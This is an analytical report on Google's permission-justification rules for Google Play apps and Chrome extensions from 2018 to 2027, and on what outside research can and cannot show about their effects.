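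Even if Google had published the split, the number of apps that lost access would not show how many had been over-requesting. Kaspersky's *New Google Play policy cuts both ways* asked why the shopping app AliExpress needed to look at the call log, which is a fair question to ask of a shop. ESET's *Changes in Phone and SMS services*, by contrast, told customers that its parental control app would lose its SOS button and its messages from parents because of the restrictions. If both apps gave up their access, each would count equally towards the 98%, although one had no obvious need for it and the other lost a safety feature. (Google later added an exception for emergency alerts, which might have covered the SOS button.)

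Ahn's statement that the remaining 2% need the data is close to circular, because the apps that kept access were the ones Google had approved. Some approvals may have been wrong, because developers could copy a ready-made reason from a supplier such as Truecaller. An independent test would take a sample of approved apps, trace what each one did with the messages, and check whether the feature would work with narrower access. A second sample, of refused apps, would show how many were wrongly rejected, but Google's posts don't describe testing either sample.

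It is also unclear how the rule caused the fall. Solanki and colleagues attribute it to paperwork, saying that Google asked developers for six pages of documentation on why they needed to read messages. If the effort of writing it put developers off, the size of the fall is weak evidence of how well reviewers could tell a good reason from a bad one.

Even so, the rule may well have caused a large fall in access. Google was threatening to remove apps, and many developers said publicly that they were giving up features as a result.

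### What outside samples can show

Researchers outside Google can also count permissions by reading apps' manifests. In *On the (Un)Reliability of Privacy Policies in Android Apps*, Verderame, Caputo and colleagues (2020) did this for 5,473 of the most popular free apps, which they downloaded in December 2019 and January 2020. They were studying privacy policies, but their results include the SMS and call-log permissions.

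The table compares their counts with Taylor and Martinovic's figures for the whole store in 2016. The last column shows how many of the 5,473 apps would have had each permission if its 2016 share had fallen by exactly 98%.

| Permission | All apps, June 2016 | Top free apps, around January 2020 | Expected after a 98% fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| READ_SMS | 1.24% | 43 apps (0.8%) | about 1 app |
| RECEIVE_SMS | 2.45% | 42 apps (0.8%) | about 3 apps |
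| READ_CALL_LOG | 2.45% | 38 apps (0.7%) | about 3 apps |

The share of apps requesting READ_SMS seems to have fallen by a little over a third, and the shares for the other two permissions by about 70%. At first sight, these figures contradict Google.

But the 2016 figures cover every app in the store, most of them little used, while the 2020 figures cover only popular ones. Popular apps generally request more permissions. In 2016, apps with at least a billion downloads averaged 8.5 dangerous permissions, compared with about 2.5 to 3 for apps with up to a million. The most popular apps also probably include many of the messaging apps and diallers that can keep their access under the rule. The share of top apps with READ_SMS may therefore have been far above 1.24% before the rule, but neither study measured it.

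The 43 apps are also compatible with a 98% fall across the whole store. If they were among the 2% that kept access, at least 2,150 apps must have had access before. Taylor and Martinovic's figures imply about 25,000 apps with READ_SMS alone in 2016, and 2% of that would be 500. The 43 popular apps could easily be among those 500, so the sample does not refute Google's figure. It doesn't confirm it either, because the sample would look much the same if 2,000 or 5,000 apps had kept access.

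To test the claim, researchers would need to count the same permissions across the whole store, or a random sample of it, shortly before October 2018 and again after March 2019. They would also need to follow individual apps to see which dropped a permission and which left the store.

In the closest independent study, *Analysis of Longitudinal Changes in Privacy Behavior of Android Applications*, Yu, Agarwal and Hong (2021) collected data on almost 1.9 million apps over ten years, but they stopped on 7 February 2019, a month before the final deadline. They compared the oldest and newest versions of 65,858 apps and found that the number of sensitive permissions in the manifest rose slightly the longer an app had been updated. Location permissions became more common, and they report no notable trend for any other. Many of the newest versions would have predated the rule, so the comparison is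 weak evidence of its effect.

Yu and colleagues found signs that apps requested more permissions than they used. The current versions listed three sensitive permissions on average, but their code appeared to use only one. Some of that gap may be due to the incomplete map of which functions need which permissions.

*A Comprehensive Analysis of Evolving Permission Usage in Android Apps* (Alkinoon, Dang and colleagues, 2025) can't be used to measure the fall in SMS requests. It covers 5,028 apps from 2019 to 2023, so it has no data from before the rule, and its yearly table lists only the most requested permissions, which do not include SMS.

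Their study also shows that a count can mislead without a total. Among malicious apps whose permissions Alkinoon and colleagues could extract, the share requesting precise location rose slightly, from 92% in 2019 to 94% in 2023. The number requesting it fell from 101 to 31, which they interpret as a possible attempt to evade detection, but the total also fell, from 110 to 33.

Rahman, Naghavi and colleagues (2022) analysed about 164,000 apps and found that fewer than 5% accessed SMS. That could also have been true before the rule, since no single SMS permission reached 4% in 2016. Magoulas compared Google Play apps from 2017 and 2022 to study the effect of the GDPR, and found that apps were using no fewer permissions overall. SMS access could still have fallen steeply, because SMS permissions were always a small part of the total.

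### Displacement to other routes

A count of SMS permissions also misses displacement, where an app gives up a restricted permission and gets the same data another way. For example, an app that gave up its SMS permission but read the user's messages through some other permission would still count as part of the 98% fall. Switching to the SMS Retriever API is not displacement, because the app then receives only the verification code meant for it.

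In June 2019, three months after the final deadline, the security company ESET (2019) reported malicious apps on Google Play that it called the first known malware to get around the new restrictions. The apps posed as a cryptocurrency exchange and read one-time codes from the notifications on the user's screen, so they needed access to notifications instead of messages. Trend Micro, another security company, reported fake photo apps that could also read verification codes after the rule came in.

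The apps that ESET found had few users, and two of them had about 50 installs each when ESET reported them to Google. ESET saw the rule as a success in one respect, because apps that steal passwords could no longer use SMS permissions to get the codes as well. Reading notifications instead was less reliable for attackers, since a notification may show only part of a message.

These cases show that displacement happened within months, but not how common it was. Security companies look for malware, so they would be unlikely to report an ordinary app that switched to notification access to keep a feature working. To measure displacement, researchers would have to check whether apps that lost SMS access after October 2018 were more likely than similar apps to add notification access.

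## The Chrome Web Store's minimum-permission rule, 2019 to 2026

Browser extensions are small programs that add functions to a browser, such as filling in passwords or blocking adverts. Project Strobe, the internal review behind the SMS restriction, also led Google to tighten its rules for Chrome extensions. On Google Play, Google had listed the uses it would accept for two kinds of data, but its Chrome Web Store rule covers every permission and allows an extension only the narrowest access its features need. When Smith announced the rule in May 2019, the store held more than 180,000 extensions, and nearly half of desktop Chrome users used extensions.

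### Why access to all sites is hard to judge

An extension's manifest can list permissions to use browser functions, such as managing downloads or cookies, and host permissions, which specify the websites on which the extension may work. A host permission can cover a single site, or it can use a pattern such as `*://*/*`, which matches every page the user opens.

The two kinds work together. The cookies permission, for example, only gives an extension access to the cookies of sites for which it also has a host permission. That is little access if the extension works only on its developer's own site, but if it can access all sites, it can also access the cookies that keep the user logged in to their email and bank.

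A password manager has to find the login form on whatever site the user visits, so it requests access to all sites. Spyware would request this access with the same line in its manifest. Google's *Chrome Web Store review process* lists what an extension can do with it, including collecting the user's browsing history, copying data from banking sites and stealing passwords. A reviewer can easily see that a torch app has no use for contacts, but it is much harder to rule out a legitimate use for access to all sites, because almost any extension that changes web pages could have one.

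Chrome offers two narrower options. The activeTab permission gives an extension temporary access to the current tab after the user invokes the extension, for instance by clicking its button. An extension requests optional permissions while it is running, when the user turns on a feature that needs them. Users also have some control. Google announced in *Trustworthy Chrome Extensions, by Default* (2018) that users would be able to limit an extension to a list of sites or make it wait for a click before it could read a page.

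### What the rule requires

Google had long advised developers to request as little access as possible. In July 2019 it published a rule requiring them to do so. Google said that from 15 October, when enforcement began, it would remove or reject extensions that broke the rule.

Google's *Program Policies* tell developers to request "the narrowest permissions necessary to implement your Product's features or services". If several permissions would work, the developer must choose the one with the least access. Developers also must not "future proof" an extension by requesting a permission for a feature they haven't built yet. Google was sending developers nearly identical text in May 2020, so the rule has hardly changed since then.

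When an update needs more access, Chrome users must accept the new permissions or disable the extension. This gives developers a reason to request everything at the start, which the ban on future-proofing forbids. According to Google's *Updated Privacy Policy & Secure Handling Requirements*, the rule applies to optional permissions too, so a developer can't avoid it by making a broad request optional.

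The Chrome rule limits each feature to its minimum scope, the narrowest access that still lets it work. Google Play also requires the feature to be part of the app's core functionality. The Chrome rule has no such test, so as written, a developer could justify access to all sites by adding a minor feature that needs it. A separate Chrome rule limits this by requiring each extension to have a single, narrow purpose. For instance, an extension that converts images and also generates bibliographies has to become two extensions.

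Even the minimum permission can be broad, because developers can only choose from those that Chrome offers. In *I lost 50,000 Chrome extension users after adding required permissions*, a developer describes needing to let one website open two pop-up windows. The permission that allowed this also covered websites' access to the camera, the microphone and the user's location. Chrome disabled the updated extension until users agreed, and 50,000 users left within a few days, compared with about 700 on a normal day. The developer thinks most of them had already stopped using the extension, but still made the permission optional.

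### What a developer submits

Before publishing, the developer fills in a privacy form, most of which Google's *Fill out the privacy fields* explains.

1. **Single purpose.** The developer describes what the extension is for.
2. **Permissions.** The form lists every permission in the manifest, with a box beside each for the justification. Google tells developers to delete any permission they don't require before they continue.
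3. **Remote code.** The developer states whether the extension runs code from outside its own package and, if so, why. Reviewers can't rely on their inspection of an extension that may fetch different code later.
4. **Data use.** The developer states what user data the extension collects and links to a privacy policy. Google may remove the extension if these statements contradict the policy or the extension's behaviour.

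Developers write the justification as free text, whereas Google Play's SMS form now has tick-boxes. Free text suits a store with no list of accepted uses, since a developer can explain a feature that Google never thought of.

Users don't see these justifications when Chrome asks them to accept a permission. The developer who lost 50,000 users would have liked Chrome to show the justifications, but admitted that developers might "stretch the truth". In 2019, Google advised developers to publish their reasons in the store listing or on an "about" page, but didn't require it.

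Since 1 August 2026, a similar standard has applied to the data an extension collects. Walton (2026) announced in *Chrome Web Store policy updates* that all such data must be "strictly necessary" to the extension's disclosed purpose and that developers must disclose all of it prominently. So a translation extension that reads a page to translate it may not also collect the page's address for market research.

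Every submission goes through automated review. Human reviewers also look at some, especially those that request sensitive permissions, according to Google's *Check on your review status*. The reviewers are supposed to verify that each permission is necessary and that the extension uses it appropriately. Most reviews take a few days, but broad host access, sensitive permissions and large amounts of code can make them longer.

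Reviewers can also read the extension's code, so they depend less on the developer's word than they would with only a form and a video. To make the code easier to check, Google banned deliberately obscured code in October 2018. Over 70% of the malicious and rule-breaking extensions it was blocking at the time contained such code.

If reviewers find a minor violation in an extension that is already in the store, the developer typically has 7 to 30 days to fix it. If the violation is more serious, Google removes the extension immediately. If the developer still hasn't fixed the problem several weeks later, Chrome disables the extension on users' computers, although they can turn it back on. Removing an Android app from Google Play, by contrast, doesn't affect people who have already installed it.

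### A translation extension with narrower access

Suppose a developer writes an extension that translates web pages. Its first version has a content script, which is code that Chrome runs inside a web page, and the manifest sets the script to run on every site. The extension can therefore read every page the user opens, including pages already in the user's language.

To narrow the access, the developer deletes that line and adds two permissions, activeTab and scripting. Chrome now gives the extension access to the current tab only after the user clicks the extension's button. The extension then inserts its script, reads the text and replaces it with the translation.

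| | Access to all sites | activeTab | activeTab and optional site access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which pages can the extension read? | Every page the user opens | Pages on which the user clicks the button | Those pages, and any on sites the user has approved |
| Can it translate automatically? | Yes, everywhere | No | Yes, on approved sites |
| Can it notice a foreign page and offer to translate it? | Yes | No | Only on approved sites |

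With activeTab alone, the user has to click again after following a link to another site. That hardly matters to someone who translates one page a week, but it would annoy someone who reads foreign news all day. The third version restores most of the convenience by letting the user choose "always translate this site", though the user then sees a permission prompt for each site.

The minimum permission depends on how the developer describes the feature. A translation extension that "translates a page when you click" needs only the activeTab permission, while one that "translates every foreign page automatically" needs access to all sites. Both features are reasonable, and a reviewer who applied the rule literally would have to accept either. The rule therefore limits how developers build a feature more than which features they can offer.

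*Avoiding a "Host Permission" Review Delay When Publishing a Chrome Extension* is a developer's account of a similar switch. The extension saved web images in other formats and ran a script on every site. The submission form carried a warning that the extension's host permission might require an "in-depth review" and delay publication. The developer rebuilt the extension with the activeTab and scripting permissions, and the only drawback was a little extra code to stop the script running twice on the same tab.

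The developer made the change to avoid the delay. Slow reviews can therefore reduce access even where a reviewer would have accepted the broader request, but only if developers know about the delay. In April 2026, *PSA* (Benz, 2026) recommended activeTab and optional host permissions to developers who wanted faster reviews. One developer, Jordi Salvat i Alabart, replied that his team had once planned to give up access to all sites after hearing hints that such access slowed reviews, although they expected the change to hurt their customers and their business. They dropped the plan because they could find no clear statement from Google.

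### Rejections that developers disputed

Google's *Troubleshooting Chrome Web Store violations* gives two common reasons for rejecting an extension for excessive permissions: the extension doesn't use the permission, or its functions don't require it. The disputes below are single cases known mainly from the developers' side, so they can't show how often reviewers make mistakes.

One developer had maintained an extension for three years when Google objected that it requested the cookies permission without using it. The extension could access one website, which the developer also ran. He appealed and explained that when a user logged in to the site, the extension used the login cookie to send requests on their behalf. Google rejected the appeal and repeated that the code did not use the permission. He then added a few useless lines that read the cookie and printed it to a log, and Google accepted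 the extension.

Google may have been right that the extension did not use the cookies permission, though he presents the objection as a mistake. The permission lets an extension call a particular set of functions for reading and changing cookies, and the code he had published did not call them. A browser can attach a login cookie to a request even if the extension lacks that permission.

The way he got it accepted is more worrying. He added lines that used the permission, but the extension still didn't need it. The rule requires that a permission be necessary, so a reviewer who checked only whether it was used would wrongly pass such code. If the reviewers had compared the code with the written justification, they could have noticed that logging a cookie did nothing for the feature.

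Google admitted a mistake in its review of Pushbullet, an extension that links a phone to a computer. XDA Developers' *The PushBullet and Join Chrome extensions are in danger of being removed* (2020) reports that Google gave the developer less than a week to fix an unspecified problem with the extension's permissions. He removed some permissions and resubmitted, but Google rejected the new version for the same stated reason. He removed more, and Google had approved the extension by the day after the article appeared. A Google developer advocate apologised for rejecting a version that had already fixed the original violation, and for not giving developers "more actionable rejections".

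Join, an extension similar to Pushbullet, received the same stock reply. Its developer repeatedly tried to justify its permissions, but Google would not tell him what to change. Google approved Join a few days after Pushbullet. The developers of both extensions had to guess which permission Google objected to, so they might easily have removed one that their extension needed.

Google now tells developers to contact support if a message doesn't identify the permission, and to appeal if they believe reviewers have overlooked a use. Since January 2025, developers have had only one appeal per violation (Soares, 2025, *Chrome Web Store policy updates*). Under that limit, the developer with the cookies permission would have had no appeals left.

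Review delays could also hurt developers whose extensions broke no rule. In spring 2026, a surge of new extensions slowed reviews for everyone. In replies to Benz, the makers of Inssist, an extension with 600,000 users, said an urgent fix had been waiting for a week while customers demanded refunds. Another developer, with 200,000 new installations a month, expected a 28-day wait for a bug fix. Several developers wanted established extensions to get priority. Google did not say how much of the delay came from checking permissions, so the minimum-permission rule may have had little to do with it.

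By August, Google had brought review times back to "expected baselines", according to *Chrome Web Store updates* (Bay, 2026). It had also limited new publishers to two extensions by default, though they can request more. The single-purpose rule requires a developer with three unrelated functions to publish three extensions, so a new publisher in that position has to request a higher limit.

### What researchers have measured

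Google doesn't appear to have published a figure for extensions like the 98% fall it reported for apps. There also doesn't seem to be an independent study comparing extensions' permissions before and after October 2019.

*A Security Analysis of Browser Extensions* (2014), which predates the rule, compared the permissions that extensions requested with those their background code used. Almost half of the extensions requested more than they used. Most of these had only one or two extra permissions, which the paper attributes to carelessness, but 192 had at least four. The count excluded unused permissions that nobody could abuse.

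*Apples and Oranges* (2015) tested whether requesting excessive permissions was a warning sign. It scored each extension by how unexpected its permissions were among similar extensions, much as Google later did with apps. In a sample of 3,828 extensions that the store had suspended and the same number chosen at random, those with more unexpected permissions were more likely to be among the suspended ones. An unusual request was therefore useful evidence that an extension might be malicious, but it didn't prove it.

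Extensions still commonly requested more access than they needed after the rule took effect. Research published in 2022 found that only 39.8% of the extensions it covered complied with "the spirit of least privilege", the principle that a program should have no more access than it needs. About 60% did not, compared with almost half in 2014. But the two studies used different samples and definitions, so this doesn't show that excessive requests increased.

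More recent figures mostly describe how much access extensions have. *Towards Browser Controls to Protect Cookies from Malicious Extensions* (2024) draws on 122,951 Chrome and 37,783 Firefox extensions collected in March 2024. It reports that 35.2% of the extensions analysed requested broad host access, and that 54.8% of those with the cookies permission could reach every cookie in the browser. Some of these were presumably password managers and other extensions with a good reason for that access. The manifests can't show how many could have used activeTab instead.

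The number of permissions can rise when an extension's access shrinks. When the image-saving extension gave up its access to every site, the permissions list in its manifest grew from two entries to four. Removing a permission can also leave access unchanged. The tabs permission lets an extension read the addresses and titles of open tabs, but an extension with access to all sites can already read the pages themselves. Google would treat the tabs permission as excessive in that case, but removing it would not improve the user's privacy. A useful study would have to measure which data an extension can reach on which sites.

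In 2023, researchers tested developers' statements about data more directly. They ran 47,200 extensions from the store, simulated a user's actions and compared the data each extension sent out with its developer's privacy statements. They found that 820 extensions, or 1.7%, sent data in ways inconsistent with those statements. About 15% of the inconsistencies the method reports are false alarms, but it also misses anything the simulated user doesn't trigger, so the true share could be higher. The researchers also found 525 pairs of privacy statements that contradicted each other.

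These results don't show how accurate the permission justifications are. A developer can describe data collection honestly and still request too much access, or give a false reason for a permission and collect no data. To check the justifications, researchers would need to obtain them from Google and compare them with the code.

### The rule and Manifest V3

Any change since 2019 may also be due to Manifest V3, a new format for extensions. Google announced in 2018 that the format would replace some functions that needed broad access with narrower ones. Extensions in this format may not run code from outside their package, whatever reason the developer gives. The minimum-permission rule, by contrast, did not change Chrome itself and depends on reviewers to apply it.

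Manifest V3 still lets developers request access to all sites. The first version of the image-saving extension used the new format and ran on every page.

The new format also stops only some malicious extensions. *Manifest V3 Unveiled* (2024) reports that 290 (56%) of the malicious extensions converted from the old format for the study could still work after a change to their manifests.

Comparing all Chrome extensions between 2019 and 2024 would mix the effects of the rule with those of the new format. Google had planned the switch for early 2023 but postponed it, and about half of Chrome's extensions still used the old format in March 2024, according to *Towards Browser Controls to Protect Cookies from Malicious Extensions*. Researchers could limit the comparison to those extensions, but developers who were slow to switch may also have been slow to narrow their permissions.

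Like Manifest V3, Google's earlier changes are a complication. From October 2018, Google gave extensions with powerful permissions an additional review, and users were gaining control over which sites an extension could read. A study would need several snapshots from before October 2019 to see whether permission requests were already falling.

It would also have to follow individual extensions, because the store's contents change quickly. *Did I Vet You Before?* (2024) reports that the number of published extensions fell by 17% in the four years from March 2020, and that 52% of all the extensions the researchers had collected were gone by the end of that period. If the average extension had less access in 2024 than in 2019, developers might have narrowed their requests, or the extensions with the broadest access might have left the store.

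## Google Play's declarations for location, files, photos, contacts and app lists, 2020 to 2026

Google Play has extended its declarations to one kind of data at a time, unlike the Chrome rule, which covered every permission at once. After text messages and call logs, Google began asking developers to justify access to a phone's background location, all its files and its list of installed apps. Photos and videos followed, and contacts and precise location are next.

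Developers who wanted SMS access mostly had to argue that a feature was core to their app, but the main question has since changed. Android now has a system picker for photos and contacts, and developers have to explain why the picker isn't enough.

### Background location, all files and installed apps

An app with background location access can track the phone even when the app isn't in use. Google's *Permissions and APIs that Access Sensitive Information* tells developers to request approximate rather than precise location, and access only while the app is in use, wherever the feature allows it. A weather app can usually manage with a rough location when the user opens it. An app that alerts a parent when a child leaves school needs background location, so its developer has to submit a declaration. Google says it may reject apps that request background location "without compelling justification",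 and it doesn't accept advertising or analytics as the sole reason for requesting any location permission.

The rules on files and app lists apply to apps built for Android 11, released in September 2020, or for later versions. Android 11 added a permission called MANAGE_EXTERNAL_STORAGE, or "all files access". Google must approve this access before the developer can publish the app, and the user must then turn it on in the phone's settings. Google recommends narrower alternatives. The Storage Access Framework lets the user choose files, and MediaStore covers media such as photos and videos. Google does not allow all files access for apps that only handle media or whose users pick each file by hand.

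A list of installed apps can reveal that someone uses a dating app, a diabetes tracker or a particular bank. An app needs the QUERY_ALL_PACKAGES permission to see the whole list. Google's *Use of the broad package (App) visibility (QUERY_ALL_PACKAGES) permission* allows it for device search, antivirus apps, file managers and browsers. Google may also make temporary exceptions for gambling apps that need the list to meet legal requirements, and for banking apps and digital wallets that use it only for security.

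Developers apply through the permissions declaration form, where Google asks for a video of the app in use. They must be able to justify why a "less intrusive method" would not be enough. The usual alternative is to name particular apps in the manifest and check only for those. This works for a shop that accepts payment through three wallet apps, but not for an antivirus app, because its developer doesn't know in advance which harmful apps it will find. Developers must revise the declaration if they change how the app uses the permission, so approval for one purpose doesn't cover a later one.

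### Why isn't the picker enough?

Google introduced its photo and video rule in October 2023 to reduce the number of apps with broad access to people's pictures. In an email to developers, *What's new in Google Play and Android* (2024), Google extended the deadline to 22 January 2025, and developers could request a further extension until 28 May. Apps that need photos only once or occasionally should use a system picker, which gives them only the photos the user selects.

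Developers who want broader access have to show why the picker "would not suffice". For example, the picker would be enough for an app where people sell second-hand bicycles, since a seller can use it to choose four pictures. An app that sorts a user's whole photo collection by date would need broader access because it has to see every picture, including new ones, and selecting 10,000 photos one by one would be impractical.

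A reviewer can check whether a picker is enough more easily than whether a feature is core. They can go through the feature step by step and look for a step that fails with the picker. By contrast, when Google refused EasyJoin Pro access to text messages, the dispute was about what the app was for, and its users could reasonably disagree.

The core-functionality test still applies, because an app qualifies only if the picker is not enough for its core functionality. If the bicycle app added a tool for finding duplicate photos, that tool would need more than the picker, but it would not be core, so it would not justify broad access. This avoids a gap in the Chrome rule, under which a minor feature can justify broad access. The SMS rule also included a question about alternatives, but only as the last one.

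Whether a picker is enough also depends on how good it is. Android Authority's *Android 17 is building a new Contacts Picker* describes the older method, which used the phone's contacts app and so varied between manufacturers. Users could pick only one contact at a time and could not choose which details to share, and many developers found they needed the full contacts permission anyway. A developer explaining in 2020 why picking wasn't enough could have given several honest reasons, most of which Android 17's picker removes.

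Google has started to withdraw old permissions as it builds alternatives. From 27 January 2027, according to Google's *Policy Deadlines*, developers may no longer use the call log to verify an account by phone call. This ends the exception that let a shop apply for access to a customer's call history just to confirm one phone number. Google always called the exceptions temporary. It now tells developers to use the SMS Retriever API or the Digital Credentials API instead.

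### The contact picker and the location button

In April 2026, Google announced similar rules for contacts and precise location. The READ_CONTACTS permission gives an app access to the whole address book, whereas the new contact picker lets the user choose which contacts to share. The app can also ask for only certain details, such as phone numbers. According to Android Authority's *Here's how Android 17 is keeping your contacts private*, the app's access to those details is temporary.

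Developers whose apps target Android 17 or later may request READ_CONTACTS only if the contact picker isn't sufficient for the app's core functionality, and they have to explain why in a declaration. "Targeting" a version means building the app to follow that version's rules. Google says developers who want contacts for sharing or inviting should switch to the picker and remove the permission. A backup app that copies the whole address book every night would have a much better case for keeping the permission.

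The policy also bars apps from disclosing or publishing the non-public details of people in the user's address book unless those people have authorised it themselves. The user can't consent on their behalf, which is one reason to limit access to contacts even when the user is willing to grant it.

The location button gives an app the user's precise location after a tap. Clubic's *Android 17 : Google va enfin empêcher les applis indiscrètes de fouiller* (2026) explains that this access lasts only for the current session. The article's examples are filling in a delivery address, which suits the button, and navigation, which needs the location throughout the journey. The developer of a navigation app can still request continuing access, but has to explain in the declaration why neither the button, which limits how long the app has access, nor approximate location, which limits how exact the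 location is, would be enough.

Google planned to apply both rules from 28 October 2026 but has since postponed them to 27 January 2027, without giving a reason in its list of deadlines. On 29 October it announced two more declarations for the following August. The table shows the narrower alternative in each case.

| Broad access | Narrower alternative | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Photos and videos | Photo picker | 22 January 2025, or 28 May 2025 with an extension |
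| The whole address book | Contact picker | 27 January 2027 |
| Continuing precise location | Location button or approximate location | 27 January 2027 |
| Devices on the local network | Device picker | 25 August 2027 |
| Changing contacts directly | Android's screens for adding or editing a contact | 25 August 2027 |

The local network rule concerns apps that connect to other devices in the home. An app that sends a video to a television could also discover the household's cameras and games console. With a device picker, the user chooses the television, so the app doesn't need permission to search the network.

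The last rule separates single edits from bulk edits. *Android is locking down permissions* (Schenck, 2026) reports that an app with permission to change contacts can currently change all of them. IlSoftware.it's *Android 18 limita l'accesso ai contatti* describes how a fraudster could use this to replace a relative's phone number with their own, so that the user calls the fraudster when trying to reach the relative. Apps that synchronise thousands of contacts with a company's server will still be able to ask for a special permission, which the user will have to turn on in the settings and the developer will have to justify to Google.

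Developers can postpone some of these rules by targeting an older version of Android, as they could with the permission dialogs that Android introduced in 2015. The contacts rule would not reach every developer until Google required new apps and updates to target Android 17.

Google has also tried to make refusals less surprising. Help Net Security's *Google Play is changing how Android apps access your contacts and location* (2026) reports that Google planned to add checks to its developer website from 27 October to flag possible problems with contacts or location before a developer submitted an app. Developers had asked for something like this under the SMS rule, when Google's support team would not comment on planned changes. Automatic checks can easily detect that an app requests READ_CONTACTS, but predicting whether a reviewer will accept the developer's reason would be harder.

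### Requests that come from the tools

Some developers may not have chosen the permissions their apps request. Tools that let people build apps with little programming often write the manifest for them. In *Help test nb202*, a forum thread about the app-building tool App Inventor, one contributor, who was angry about Google's photo rule, warned that adding a particular block to an app put all the storage permissions in its manifest. A developer who used that block might learn about the permissions only when Google asked for a justification.

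Makers of app-building tools can also reduce requests for many apps at once. After Google announced the location rule but before it came into force, the app-building service Adalo made approximate location the default, according to *New Location Permission Options When Publishing Android Apps*. Its customers can still choose precise location or none, but they have to change a setting and republish the app to do so. Adalo made this change without a reviewer reading any developer's reasons. It will probably remove some unneeded requests, though a developer who overlooks the setting could lose precise location that their app needs.

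### The list of installed apps as a test case

The app list provides the best evidence so far of what happens when a store restricts a permission but leaves open another way to get the same data. *Permission Granted?* (Gagel, Heider and Heid, 2026) describes a way to get the list of installed apps without the restricted permission. The researchers, at the Fraunhofer Institute for Secure Information Technology in Germany, disclosed the method responsibly but say it "intentionally remains unrestricted". They analysed the top 2,000 apps on Google Play and found some already using it.

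Google's policy also covers ways of getting a similarly broad view of installed apps without the QUERY_ALL_PACKAGES permission. Developers may use these methods only for core functionality that users can see, and may not sell the list or share it for advertising or analytics, however they obtained it. But they have to submit the declaration for QUERY_ALL_PACKAGES only if that permission is in the manifest. An app that uses another method can reach the store without anyone asking why it needs the list, unless Google detects the method during its other checks.

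This also affects which reasons the reviewers see. An antivirus developer has a good reason to want the list, so they can request the permission and fill in the form. A developer who wants it for advertising has no acceptable reason and a strong incentive to use the other route. If many developers behaved this way, most declarations would be honest and fewer apps would have the permission, but advertisers would still collect the same data.

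The study does not show how many developers switched to the other method because of Google's rule. Some may have used it all along. The abstract describes an analysis of popular apps, not a comparison of the same apps before and after the restriction. Using the method also doesn't prove misuse, since a bank could use the list to look for harmful apps. To identify switching and misuse, researchers would have to follow individual apps over time, as with SMS access, and trace what each one did with the list.

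Libraries inside an Android app share the app's permissions, so a permission approved for the developer can also give data to a third party that never justified needing it. Heid, Sonntag and Heider (2025), in *Revisiting Permission Piggybacking of Third-Party Libraries in Android Apps*, studied advertising and tracking libraries that use the app's permissions instead of requesting their own. If Google approves precise location for a navigation app, an advertising library in that app could read the location too. Google's policy restricts how the developer may use the data, but a reviewer who only checks whether the directions work won't find out what the library does.

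Akanji and colleagues (2026) examined two further sources of exposure, Android's permission groups and the custom permissions that apps can define themselves. They found that the weakening of users' consent persisted "despite a decade of platform hardening" and affected widely used and preinstalled apps as well as obscure utilities. A store's declaration is little help with preinstalled apps, because the phone's manufacturer installs them.

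Android can block some misuse that a declaration form doesn't prevent. Help Net Security's *Android 17 second beta expands privacy controls* (2026) reports that Android 17 makes most apps wait three hours before they can read a text message containing a one-time code. Most codes will have expired by then, so the delay protects users even if a reviewer has wrongly approved an app's SMS permission. The user's default messaging app and approved companion apps are exempt, so Google still has to decide which companion apps to trust.

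The equivalent for the app list would be to restrict every function that reveals which apps are installed. That could break apps with legitimate uses for those functions, which may be why Google has left the other method open. While that method remains open, counting requests for QUERY_ALL_PACKAGES will not show how many apps can see the list.

### Nextcloud and all files access

Nextcloud makes open-source software for storing and sharing files that competes with services such as Google Drive. Its Android app could automatically upload any type of file from a phone. In September 2024, Google rejected an update to the app and told the company to remove the all-files permission or use a "more privacy aware replacement". Nextcloud published its account of the dispute in May 2025.

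Google based its case on the sensitivity of the permission. Neowin's *Google reverses course after blocking Nextcloud Files app* reports that Google cited security concerns and suggested the Storage Access Framework or MediaStore. Both suggestions follow Google's *Use of all files access (MANAGE_EXTERNAL_STORAGE) permission* and its wider policy, which favor narrower access whenever it is sufficient. In many storage apps, users choose each file they want to upload, and Google would have been right to refuse the permission to an app like that.

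Nextcloud replied that neither alternative could support its feature. MediaStore would not let the app upload files other than media, such as documents. The company said the Storage Access Framework was for exposing Nextcloud's own files to other apps, and concluded that the reviewer had misunderstood how its app worked. That description of the framework was incomplete, because it also lets an app open files and folders that a user selects. A stronger argument would have been that selecting folders by hand is a poor substitute for uploading everything automatically.

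Nextcloud appealed several times and says it received only stock answers or links to documentation. With bug fixes waiting to be released, it eventually removed the permission, and Google accepted an update that could upload only photos and videos. The app had roughly a million users on Google Play. People who installed it from F-Droid, an alternative app store, kept the full version because Google had not changed Android itself.

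On 15 May 2025, about eight months after the refusal, Google contacted Nextcloud and offered to restore the permission. Nextcloud had by then made its complaint public. TechRadar's *Google backs down and restores Nextcloud app permission* described the decision as a response to "all the heat".

This was probably a false rejection, because automatic upload was central to the app and neither of Google's suggestions clearly replaced it. Google's offer to restore access is further evidence of a mistake, although the company might have been responding to bad publicity while still thinking the refusal was correct. The published complaint got a result within days, after months of unsuccessful appeals. Tasker had a similar experience under the SMS rule. A developer with fewer users or less press interest might still not have regained access.

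Nextcloud accused Google of using its control of Android against a competitor. It said that Google's own apps and those of several large companies had kept the permission. In 2021 it had joined about 40 other organisations in a complaint to the European Union about similar behaviour, and it said that nothing had happened since. But the refusal doesn't prove that Google meant to harm a competitor. Nextcloud itself suggested that it got stock replies because reviewers either had orders to ignore its complaints or were incompetent.

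The conflict of interest exists whichever explanation is right. When Google wrongly refuses a rival storage app, some of the rival's customers may switch to Google Drive, so Google has less reason to correct the mistake quickly. Google could reduce this problem by letting developers appeal to someone outside the company, or by publishing approval rates for apps that compete with its own and for similar apps that don't, along with the justifications for its own apps. Google said in 2019 that it had reviewed its own apps under the SMS rule by the same criteria, but outsiders could not verify this.

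### Why blocked apps don't show how common over-requests are

Google's annual safety reports have included counts of apps it stopped from getting excessive access to data. These counts show that reviewers are refusing requests, but not what share of apps request more access than they need or whether that share is falling.

As with the malicious apps that Alkinoon and colleagues counted, the number means little without a total. If Google blocked 100,000 of a million submissions in one year and 50,000 of 400,000 in the next (invented numbers), the count would halve, but the share of submissions blocked would rise from 10% to 12.5%. The unit also matters, because if Google counts submissions, a developer who tries five times with the same unneeded permission could add five to the count.

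The count can also move in the wrong direction. If developers learn about the contacts rule and delete READ_CONTACTS before they submit their apps, Google will have nothing to block, and the count won't include the rule's greatest success. If Google introduces a declaration for another permission or improves its detection, the count may rise even though developers are requesting no more than before.

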